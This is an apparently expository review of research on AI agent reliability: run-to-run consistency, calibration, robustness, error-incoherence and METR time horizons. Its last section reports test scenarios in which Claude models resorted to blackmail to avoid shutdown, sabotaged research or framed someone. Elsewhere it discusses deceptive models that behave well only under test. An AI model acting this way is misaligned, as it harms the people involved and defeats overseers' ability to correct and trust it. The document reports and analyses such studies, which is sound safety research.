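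task loss + λ₁ × D₁ + λ₂ × D₂

where D₁ and D₂ measure how much the agent's choice of tool differs between versions. For D₁, the agent's reasoning stays fixed and only the names change. For D₂, the agent responds separately to the two versions, and the method compares its average choices. Because the task loss still rewards correct calls, the agent can't do well merely by making the same wrong choice each time.

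The team tested two small models on 2,501 single requests. The tests changed the tools and requests in ways that had not appeared in training, such as typing errors, misleading extra tools and cheaper or faster versions of the right tool.

| Accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B, original | Qwen2.5-3B, changed | Qwen3.5-4B, original | Qwen3.5-4B, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 73.3% | 40.6% | 84.8% | 76.4% |
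| Same model, with neutral names in the test | 70.7% | 49.5% | 84.6% | 73.4% |
| Training on varied tool lists, with neutral names | 74.0% | 54.2% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| The same, with the consistency terms | 74.9% | 56.1% | 85.0% | 80.7% |

The full method improved accuracy under changed conditions by 15.5 points for one model and 4.3 for the other, with no loss on the original tools. Most of the gain came from neutral names and varied training examples, while the consistency terms contributed only 1.9 and 1.0 points. Tajdini and colleagues trained each version only once, so we can't tell whether differences this small would appear again in another training run. The method also needs extra attempts at every training task.

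The shopping agent improved more. After similar training, it scored 81.0 with neutral names and 76.0 with "find" and "press". When the team swapped the two original names, so that each suggested the wrong action, both the original and the retrained agent scored zero.

These experiments measure differences between presentations of a task, not between repeated runs of the same presentation. An agent could perform equally well with every tool list and still fail one run in five. The team also tested Qwen3.5-4B on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, which are longer. The consistency-trained agent's score dropped the least when the tools or requests changed, but the agent trained with standard reinforcement learning scored higher both with the original tools and under every group of changes.

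## The Princeton study and other repeated-run tests of current agents

Developers of commercial models rarely release versions from before and after each stage of training, but outsiders can still give the finished models the same tasks several times and compare newer releases with older ones. Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University did this with 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while reliability improved only slightly. Their results show how dependable commercial agents have become, but can't isolate the effect of feedback training because they compare only finished models.

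### Fifteen models, tested in four ways

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) and the newest was Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). Each model attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions each have one short correct answer but may require browsing the web, running code or reading files. The models also attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The full airline set has 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers in the grading key.

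Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What the team did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran every task five times | Whether outcomes, actions and costs were the same each time |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, made tools fail, and changed field names and date formats | Accuracy as a share of normal accuracy |
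| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100 | Whether its confidence matched its success |
| Safety | Had GPT-4o look for broken rules and grade their severity | How often the agent broke a rule, and how much harm that could do |

The rewordings imitated hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately, because an average could hide rare disasters.

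### The consistency formula

The main measure of consistency concerns outcomes:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. If four of the five runs succeed, p is 0.8 and the task scores 0.36. If all five succeed, it scores 1. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because its outcome never changes.

| Successes in five runs | Score for the task |
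|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

Expanding the square gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), so the score is one minus four times the run-to-run variance defined in the first section. Agent A, which has an 80% chance of solving each task, has a true consistency of 0.36, while Agent B, which always solves the same 80% of tasks, has a consistency of 1.

With only five runs, the measured score tends to be too high because runs sometimes agree by chance. Agent A would score about 0.49 on average. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score about 0.20, although its true consistency is zero.

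An earlier version of the paper calculated this measure incorrectly, and Rabanser and colleagues corrected it after readers noticed. Some figures on the team's public dashboard appear to predate the correction. They seem to give the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome, since every figure for the 26 airline tasks is a whole number of 26ths. This measure is still useful but stricter, because a task with four successes in five runs counts the same as one with three. A share of 77% would correspond to a score between 0.78 and 0.85 on the corrected formula.

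On the airline tasks, this share ranged from 31% to 77% across the 13 agents in Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. On GAIA, it ranged from 52% to 72% across the 12 agents in Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*. Even the most consistent agent had mixed results on about a quarter of the tasks. Differences between agents are less certain, because one airline task changes the share by almost 4 percentage points. An agent with a measured share of 50% could have a true share from about 30% to 70%.

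### Changes since 2024

Calibration has improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's models, and so has compliance with the rules. Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page shows how poorly calibrated an older model, from October 2024, was. It succeeded in 42% of runs on the airline tasks. Its calibration score was 0.53, meaning its confidence was off by an average of 47 percentage points. If it was always overconfident, its average confidence was about 89%. Its overall predictability score was also 0.53, which is what an agent with the same success rate would get by reporting 89% confidence on every task.

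The same model broke at least one rule in 33% of tasks. The average severity of those violations was 0.58, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of these two numbers, or 1 − 0.33 × 0.58 = 0.81. The newest models break far fewer rules, and most of their violations are not severe. The most common violation is still a financial error, such as refunding too much.

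Consistency has hardly changed. Agents also remain poor at telling which of their own attempts succeeded, an ability that Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. An agent can be well calibrated without this ability. For example, an agent that solves 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't use that confidence to decide which results to check.

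On GAIA, most agents had a modest ability to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones by confidence, but this ability did not improve overall, and it got worse in some of the newest models. On the airline tasks, it generally improved from a very low level. For most models, discarding the lowest-confidence answers was still no better than discarding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

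Most models were robust to failing tools and renamed fields, but some were sensitive to wording. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept only 74% of its normal accuracy when the team reworded its instructions. Several models also lost a lot of accuracy on reworded GAIA questions. A slight misreading does limited damage in a customer-service task because there are few valid sequences of actions, but on GAIA it can lead the agent to run an entirely different web search.

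The agents' high scores when tools fail may be partly due to a lenient test. The team's software injects a fault into 20% of tool calls, but the code printed in the paper then makes up to three recovery attempts itself, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three fail only 10.5% of the time, so an agent would see a fault in about 2% of calls.

### Actions and costs

Rabanser and colleagues also compared the actions agents took in different runs. One score is based on how often each type of action occurs in two runs, and another on how many edits would turn one sequence of actions into the other. On GAIA, agents scored 0.66 to 0.83 on the first measure and 0.49 to 0.73 on the second. The team concludes that agents reliably choose similar actions but vary their order.

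The gap between the frequency score and the sequence score is weaker evidence of reordering than it seems, because the two scores use different scales. Suppose one run searches, reads and answers, while another searches twice, then reads and answers. The order is the same, but the frequency score is about 0.98 and the sequence score is 0.75. Agents that sometimes repeat a step would therefore produce a similar gap without ever changing the order.

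Agents' resource use also varied from run to run. The dashboard's resource scores imply a standard deviation of 37% to 62% of each agent's average on GAIA, and 16% to 26% on the airline tasks. A company that pays per model call would struggle to predict its bill for open-ended work.

### Smaller models can be just as consistent

Calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with model size, but smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the consistency formula scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success.

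In the older GAIA figures, the most consistent agent had the same outcome in all five runs on 72% of tasks, but it succeeded in only 20% of runs. It therefore solved at most 20% of tasks every time and failed at least 52% of them every time. The most accurate agent succeeded in 75% of runs and had the same outcome in all five runs on 64% of tasks, so it solved at least 39% of tasks every time. Users would find the most accurate agent far more dependable, although it is less consistent.

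An agent's consistency score can fall as the agent learns, because it may solve newly learned tasks only some of the time, as the previous section explained. Suppose a developer tests an older and a newer agent on the same 100 tasks.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it always solves | 10 | 40 |
| Tasks it solves half the time | 10 | 40 |
| Tasks it never solves | 80 | 20 |
| Success rate | 15% | 60% |
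| Outcome consistency | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| pass^5 | 10% | 41% |

The newer agent is four times as likely to succeed in all five runs of a task, but its consistency score is lower. Outcome consistency can therefore stay flat even as agents become much more likely to succeed in every run. The same effect appears within individual models, some of which were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to low accuracy and repeated failure.

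### Do developers get what they train for?

Calibration and safety have improved, while consistency and discrimination have not. Rabanser and colleagues think this may be because developers train for the qualities that improved. They say they can't confirm this because developers keep their training methods private. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary on the project's website, goes further and calls the pattern "evidence that intentional optimization works".

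The study can't test this suggestion because it doesn't vary training separately from other factors. The 15 models differ in size, data, training methods and much else, so comparing them can't replace the controlled comparison described in the first section.

Some of the improvement in calibration could also happen without any training for it. If an agent always reports 89% confidence and its success rate rises from 42% to 83%, its calibration score rises from 0.53 to 0.94, although its confidence still doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. The same effect appeared in the study when the team removed the faulty airline tasks and the agents' calibration improved, even though the agents had not changed.

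Some agents now report their confidence differently, so higher accuracy isn't the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, while earlier models were often overconfident. Better arithmetic could also explain part of the improvement in compliance, because a miscalculated refund counts as a broken rule. Developers still have a reason to try training for consistency, since accuracy gains alone don't seem to have produced much of it.

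### Temperature and scaffolds

For most models, the team set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word every time. Runs can still differ because servers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many other requests they are processing. These differences can reverse a close choice between two words, after which the runs may diverge. People often use agents at higher temperatures, so the study may overstate how consistent those agents are in practice.

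Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so the team left them at their default settings. Only one of the five models from 2024 was a reasoning model, compared with five of the ten later ones. Newer models as a group may therefore have run with more randomness, which could hide some improvement in consistency. Reasoning models were still more reliable overall, but not significantly more consistent on the airline tasks.

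The team also ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its requests. A different scaffold might retry failed steps or check the final answer, which could change the results even with the same model. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, two scaffolds that many programmers use.

### Would a more capable agent need a separate test?

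One objection to the study is that the problems it measures will disappear once agents stop failing. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always reports 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues agree, but argue that current agents are far from never failing and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

Under this formula, an agent's success rate sets a minimum for its consistency. If the overall success rate is m, run-to-run variance can be at most m(1 − m), so true consistency must be at least (2m − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at a success rate of 80%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Measuring consistency separately is therefore very informative at 80%, where it could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, but adds little at 99%.

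Consistency is also not always desirable, for example in brainstorming, and an agent that tries several approaches may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest that companies choose measures that suit how they use agents.

### Repeating fifty professional tasks

The trust study by Sediqin and colleagues, introduced in the first section, gives more recent evidence. Its 108 tasks come from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional work. The team repeated 50 of them and excluded runs that failed for outside reasons, such as a crashed server. The table shows how many of the 50 tasks changed band (pass, partial or fail) for each model.

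| Model | Tasks with varying results |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% |

Sonnet's figure shows how uncertain such a ranking is. Its results varied on 23 of these 50 tasks, but in a separate set of five runs on 87 tasks, including these 50, they varied on only 25%. At that rate, about 13 of the 50 would have varied. Chance would not usually produce a gap this large, although five runs can easily misclassify a task, as the first section showed. Sediqin and colleagues report both figures and describe each result as a sample.

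In the 87-task test, about 78% of the variance in Sonnet's scores was between tasks and 22% was between runs of the same task, so Sonnet was closer to Agent B than to Agent A. The variation between runs was concentrated in a few tasks. The standard deviation of the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.007 for the typical task but 0.35 for the tasks that changed band. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time.

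In the repeated runs, agents usually did worse on tasks where the recorded pass was unstable and better on tasks where the recorded failure was unstable. These changes almost cancelled out, so the average score moved by 0.03 or less for every model. A single run can therefore be enough to estimate a model's average score, but not to find out which tasks it can do reliably.

Sediqin and colleagues repeated the exercise with 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a text command line. Between 27% and 42% of tasks changed from pass to fail or back, depending on the model. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 varied less than their predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, but chance could explain the differences. On Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5 varied more than Opus 5, so this study doesn't show a clear trend towards consistency either.

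### Unclear instructions and changing plans

Other researchers have looked for the causes of inconsistency and tried to remove them without further training. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work in office software, web browsers and other programs. One agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks in at least one of ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

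To test whether random word choice makes agents inconsistent, the team removed it from three small models, along with the variation that comes from sharing a server. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL. Even then, every model's success rate on single runs was noticeably higher than the share of tasks it solved in all three, presumably because small differences on the computer made the runs diverge. Making each agent follow one plan, written before its first attempt, gave no consistent further improvement.

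The team also made cosmetic changes to the environment, and the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell by a smaller amount that could be due to chance, and Kimi 2.5's hardly changed.

Clearer instructions helped more. Many tasks allowed several reasonable interpretations, but the grader accepted only one, so the team rewrote the instructions to state what the grader required. In another test, they kept the original instructions and let the agent retry a failed task up to five times, with or without feedback from a simulated user about what it had misunderstood. The table gives the success rate for a single attempt, counting any retries as part of that attempt, followed by the share of tasks solved in all three attempts.

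| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 57.6%, 45.4% | 70.2%, 61.2% | 50.8%, 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 68.1%, 57.6% | 73.1%, 67.3% | 55.5%, 38.2% |
| Retries without specific feedback | 64.5%, 55.7% | 73.2%, 66.8% | 62.3%, 49.6% |
| Retries with specific feedback | 73.0%, 63.2% | 77.4%, 70.6% | 72.7%, 63.4% |

The gap between the two figures in each cell comes from successes on tasks that the agent solved only some of the time. With clearer instructions, the gap narrowed from 12.2 to 10.5 points for GPT-5 and from 9.0 to 5.8 for Claude, so these agents improved in both accuracy and consistency. For Kimi, the gap widened from 15.1 to 17.3 points. The clearer instructions mostly helped it solve more tasks, but only some of the time.

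The team also tested whether agents fail because they change their plans between runs. Starting with the clearer instructions, they compared an agent's successful and failed runs, wrote a plan based on what had worked, and gave it to the agent for its next runs. Kimi's success rate rose only from 55.5% to 56.7%, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 38.2% to 43.5%. This is unusually direct evidence that consistency changed, because the higher average explains so little of the second increase.

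After a second round of planning, GPT-5 solved 65.1% of tasks in all three runs, up from 57.6%. The plans did not help Claude, whose share fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round and recovered to 66.2% after the second. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect this was because Claude often solves tasks by writing code, which makes changes that don't appear on the screen. The system that compared the runs could miss those changes, so its advice could be incomplete.

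Every successful remedy depended on information an agent would not normally have. The clearer instructions came from the grading code, the simulated user knew how the grader had judged the attempt, and the plans relied on correct labels for earlier runs of the same task. The gains are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a company should expect.

In practice, much of this information would have to come from the user. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues recommend that agents ask when a request is ambiguous, which could prevent errors that more consistency would not fix. But it may be hard to train an agent to ask at the right time. Cursor, for example, found that Composer learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits.

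## How errors split into systematic and random parts as tasks get longer

An agent that works for hours takes many more steps than one that answers a single question, and it can go wrong at any of them. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether errors on longer tasks are mostly systematic or mostly random. The study, which came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic, tests a conjecture by one contributor, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. Many people who worry about AI instead expect a capable system to pursue a wrong goal competently, in which case its failures should be consistent.

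### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

With runs scored 1 or 0 and q as the agent's chance of success on a task, as in the first section, the average squared distance from a perfect score is 1 − q, the error rate. It splits exactly into two parts:

1 − q = (1 − q)² + q(1 − q)

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the agent's average result and the right one. The second part is the familiar run-to-run variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both summed over all tasks:

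error-incoherence = sum of the variances / sum of the errors

An error-incoherence of 0 means the agent makes the same errors every time, while a value near 1 means almost all of its errors are random. With pass-or-fail scores, it is the chance that the agent succeeds when someone picks a failed run at random and repeats the task.

This share can rise while the agent improves. Suppose a developer tests an older and a newer agent on 100 tasks.

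| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it always solves | 40 | 66 |
| Tasks it sometimes solves | 40 (half the time) | 32 (three times in four) |
| Tasks it never solves | 20 | 2 |
| Error rate | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 60% |

The newer agent makes fewer errors of both kinds. Its systematic errors fell faster, so a larger share of the remaining errors is random.

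A higher success rate can by itself raise error-incoherence. With pass-or-fail scores, error-incoherence equals the success rate multiplied by the share of total variance that lies between runs. Agent A from the first section, which solves every task 80% of the time, has an error-incoherence of 80%. If it improved to 90% on every task, its error-incoherence would rise to 90%, even though all of its variance lies between runs in both cases.

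Statisticians usually measure bias and variance across many retrained versions of a model. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and varied only its random word choices and, in some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. Their results therefore don't show how much a second training run would change the model.

### Thirty answers to each question

The team tested four reasoning models or families: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The experiments date from summer 2025, so they don't cover current models. The tasks were:

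- GPQA, a set of difficult science questions
- MMLU, a test of general knowledge
- SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes 500 real software issues
- questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected

The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they collected three answers with each of ten sets of worked examples. When they checked this with 100 answers per question from o3-mini, the overall averages settled after around 30 answers, though figures for individual questions might not.

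On SWE-bench, the team scored each unit test separately, so a program that passes nine tests out of ten has an error of 0.1. For multiple-choice questions, the main measure used KL divergence instead of squared distance. If a model picks the right letter 60% of the time and one particular wrong letter otherwise, error-incoherence on that question is 60% with squared distance but nearly 100% with KL divergence, which counts almost all of the error as random whenever the right letter is clearly the model's most common answer. The team asked the commercial models for a probability for each option, which should have reduced this effect. It also reports the same trends with squared distance.

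### The effect of longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them or how many actions it took, and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer runs. They call this their most robust finding.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so the team split the runs of each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves had similar accuracy, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. The team found the same result on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions.

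This comparison removes the effect of difficulty, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes random errors. A run may be long because the agent has already hit an unusual problem. The team also set larger reasoning budgets, which is closer to an experiment. Accuracy then improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Wrong answer keys could also explain part of the difference between easy and hard questions. The team assumed that every key was correct. If a question's key is wrong, a model that always answers it correctly appears to make the same error every time. Such cases would make up a larger share of the errors on easy questions, where models make few real errors.

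The study did not test why random errors make up a larger share of the total in longer runs. Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it, but this alone would not raise its share. If each step adds the same small systematic error and an independent random one, then after n steps bias² has grown by a factor of n² and variance only by a factor of n, so the random share has fallen. For it to rise, small random errors would have to lead to larger ones, as they do in robots trained by imitation, or the agent would have to be better at avoiding systematic errors than random ones.

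### Larger models on easy and hard questions

The team studied the effect of model size by comparing Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

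A higher success rate tends to raise error-incoherence, so the slight rise on the hardest questions is weak evidence that larger models behave less consistently. The fall on easy questions is more informative because it goes against this tendency. Repeating an easy question is less likely to correct the few errors a larger model still makes.

Other model families gave broadly similar results, but Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Across the Qwen3 tests, reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

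Variance's share of the error rose most clearly with model size in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Because the networks were so small and learned only by imitation, the result may not apply to language models trained on rewards.

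### Averaging several answers

If a model gives E independent answers and the user averages them, the expected error becomes

bias² + variance / E

Given the figures in the table above, averaging the scores of four runs would lower the squared error from 0.40 to 0.325 for the older agent and from 0.10 to 0.055 for the newer one. Averaging more runs can't lower the error below the bias², which is 0.30 for the older agent and 0.04 for the newer one.

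The team confirmed this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging the probabilities it gave to the options. As the number of answers in each average (E) rose to 32, variance fell in proportion to 1/E and bias stayed the same.

An agent often can't repeat a task and average the results, because its actions change the world. A coding agent can attempt the same repair on several copies of a project, but a support agent can't issue the same refund several times to compare the outcomes. It could still draft several possible next steps and compare them before acting, which would reduce the randomness in that decision but wouldn't undo earlier ones.

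### A badly specified objective

Bias has two possible sources, and Hägele and colleagues write it as their sum:

bias = bias from imperfect training + bias from the wrong objective

The first term is the gap between the model's average behaviour and the training objective. The second is the gap between that objective and what the developer intended. Better training can shrink the first gap and the variance, but not the second gap. The team therefore worries that, when the objective is badly specified, systematic error will make up most of the total error as models improve.

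The researchers think poorly defined success was not a meaningful problem in their own tasks, since an exam answer or unit test defines success fairly well. Human feedback often defines it less well, as the GPT-4o update showed. The study's finding about random errors may therefore not hold for an agent trained on human approval.

### Does random error make a wrong goal less likely?

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, disputes this interpretation and the measure behind it.

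One objection is that error-incoherence does not measure how large or dangerous the errors are. The post gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is random, but it could still pursue a harmful goal. Conversely, a broken model that always gives the same output has an error-incoherence of zero.

The post also argues that the paper selectively emphasised its results on model size. In most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. In Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five question groups. The post is more favourable about the task-length finding, which it says the paper could honestly have reported on its own.

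Another objection is that a model can be consistently wrong because it lacks an ability, not because it has a different goal, as when a small network repeatedly misses the lowest point of a function. According to the post, the paper also ignores models that behave well during tests to deceive their developers.

The research team accepted some of this criticism in replies to the post. One reply said that "coherence" was a confusing name for the consistency of errors across repeated answers, and that some of the writing overstated the implications for AI safety. The team revised its blog post, and the current paper uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier abstract used "incoherence".

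Another reply, in defense of the main argument, was that a deceptive model would count as biased because it would consistently produce an outcome its developers did not want. That is true on tasks where the deception shows. But if the model behaves well throughout the test and badly only afterwards, the test can't measure the bias.

Commenters disagreed about how much an agent's random behaviour reveals about its goals. One argued that a capable agent with a fixed wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue it and have little reason to vary its behaviour, so random failures would be some evidence against such a goal. Another replied that the best strategy is sometimes random, as in games where a predictable player loses, so a very capable agent could score as incoherent.

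An agent that makes more mistakes does not automatically have a larger random share of error. If its success rate falls from 80% to 50% on every task, its error-incoherence also falls from 80% to 50%. The measured rise in error-incoherence with task length is therefore a real finding about these tasks, although one commenter called it trivial because people and models make more mistakes on harder tasks. It is weak evidence about the goals a much more capable system would have.

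### The random error that training leaves

The study shows that a lot of random error remains after post-training, especially on long tasks. It doesn't show how much random error post-training removed, because all the models in the main comparisons had already been through it. Hägele and colleagues also compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3, but they report only accuracy for these. Since the base and tuned weights are public, other researchers could split the errors of both into systematic and random parts.

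Yang, Li and Holtzman's results for Llama 3 70B give a rough idea of what such a test might find. If the published spread is typical of the questions, multiplying the share of variance between runs by accuracy gives an error-incoherence of about 35% for the base version and 13% for the tuned version.

The two studies are compatible because training can remove much of a model's random error on exam questions and still leave enough to matter over hundreds of actions.

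### METR's 50% and 80% time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, directly measures how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, not the time the agent takes. METR runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve to its success rate. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts 80%.

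The fitted curve has the form

odds of success = (h / t)^b

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls. Suppose h is 4 hours and b is 2/3. The model then has a 50% chance on a four-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 39% on an eight-hour task. Its 99% horizon would be about 15 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

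The curve combines differences between tasks with differences between runs. METR breaks down the results for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

If the mixed tasks averaged 50%, GPT-5's error-incoherence on this group was at most about 17%, so repeating a failed run would have succeeded no more than about one time in six. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because six runs can miss an occasional failure or success, but most of GPT-5's error on these tasks still seems to have been systematic. This doesn't contradict the rise that Hägele and colleagues found, because these tasks cover only one range of lengths and so can't show a trend.

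Horizons have grown quickly. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the 50% horizon of models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because METR's suite had few very long tasks. According to METR's tracker, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

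METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon, like most of METR's headline figures, the model would still fail half of such tasks. METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so the tasks that models complete 80% of the time have also become longer.

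Agents do much worse on ordinary work inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents completed real research tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work affected success more than doubling the task length did. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for systems that run finished models. On a chart of task length, some of the spread that looks like the result of longer tasks being harder may therefore come from the mix of work.

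Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and its human testers start with little background knowledge, much like new employees. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. But OpenAI uses its own estimates of human time and its own definition of success, so the gap between its figures and METR's does not directly measure the benchmark's error.

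The November update also included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff thought none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automatic rewards are hard to build for such tasks, so developers would have to rely more on human feedback.

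## Rare severe failures by feedback-trained agents

METR's time horizons don't reflect tail severity, the harm done by the rarest and worst failures. Most of the evidence on tail severity comes from tests that tempt an agent to misbehave and from a few real incidents in 2026.

### Chat training and agentic behaviour

Anthropic has tested models in fictional workplaces where an agent reads email, uses tools and finds that it could reach its goal or avoid shutdown through serious misconduct. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

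*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer account, traces the behaviour to a gap in training. Nearly all of the data meant to make the Claude 4 models helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat-based RLHF data, with no agentic tool use. That had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat.

The team also considered whether flawed rewards had encouraged the misconduct, but when Anthropic ran a small version of its alignment training on a smaller model, the misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that when training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes many stories about AIs that turn on people. In one scenario, the model misbehaved much more when the agent had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

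*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models identical prompts with and without tools. The models broke the rules in 0% of text-only chats and in up to 85% of runs with tools. This is partly because a model without tools can't carry out a forbidden operation. But the models also refused properly in the chats, so a tester who saw only the chats would have expected the agents to behave well.

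The objective in the first section helps explain the gap. It averages the reward over the training prompts, so a situation missing from them doesn't affect the average, and the model's behaviour there depends on how well what it learned from other prompts carries over. The reward model has the same limitation. When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's reward model to select good examples of agents resisting temptation, the results were worse than with another AI judge. They think the reward model was poor at recognising good behaviour in these settings.

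A product can fail severely more often without any change to its model if agentic tasks become a larger share of its work. Suppose a model fails severely in 0.01% of chats and 1% of agentic tasks. Increasing the agentic share from 1% to 50% would raise the overall rate of severe failures from about 0.02% to about 0.5%, an increase of about 25 times.

### Which remedies carried over

Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misconduct across three tests, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

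| Further training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an agent resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the agent also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that data | about 1% |
| Chats advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

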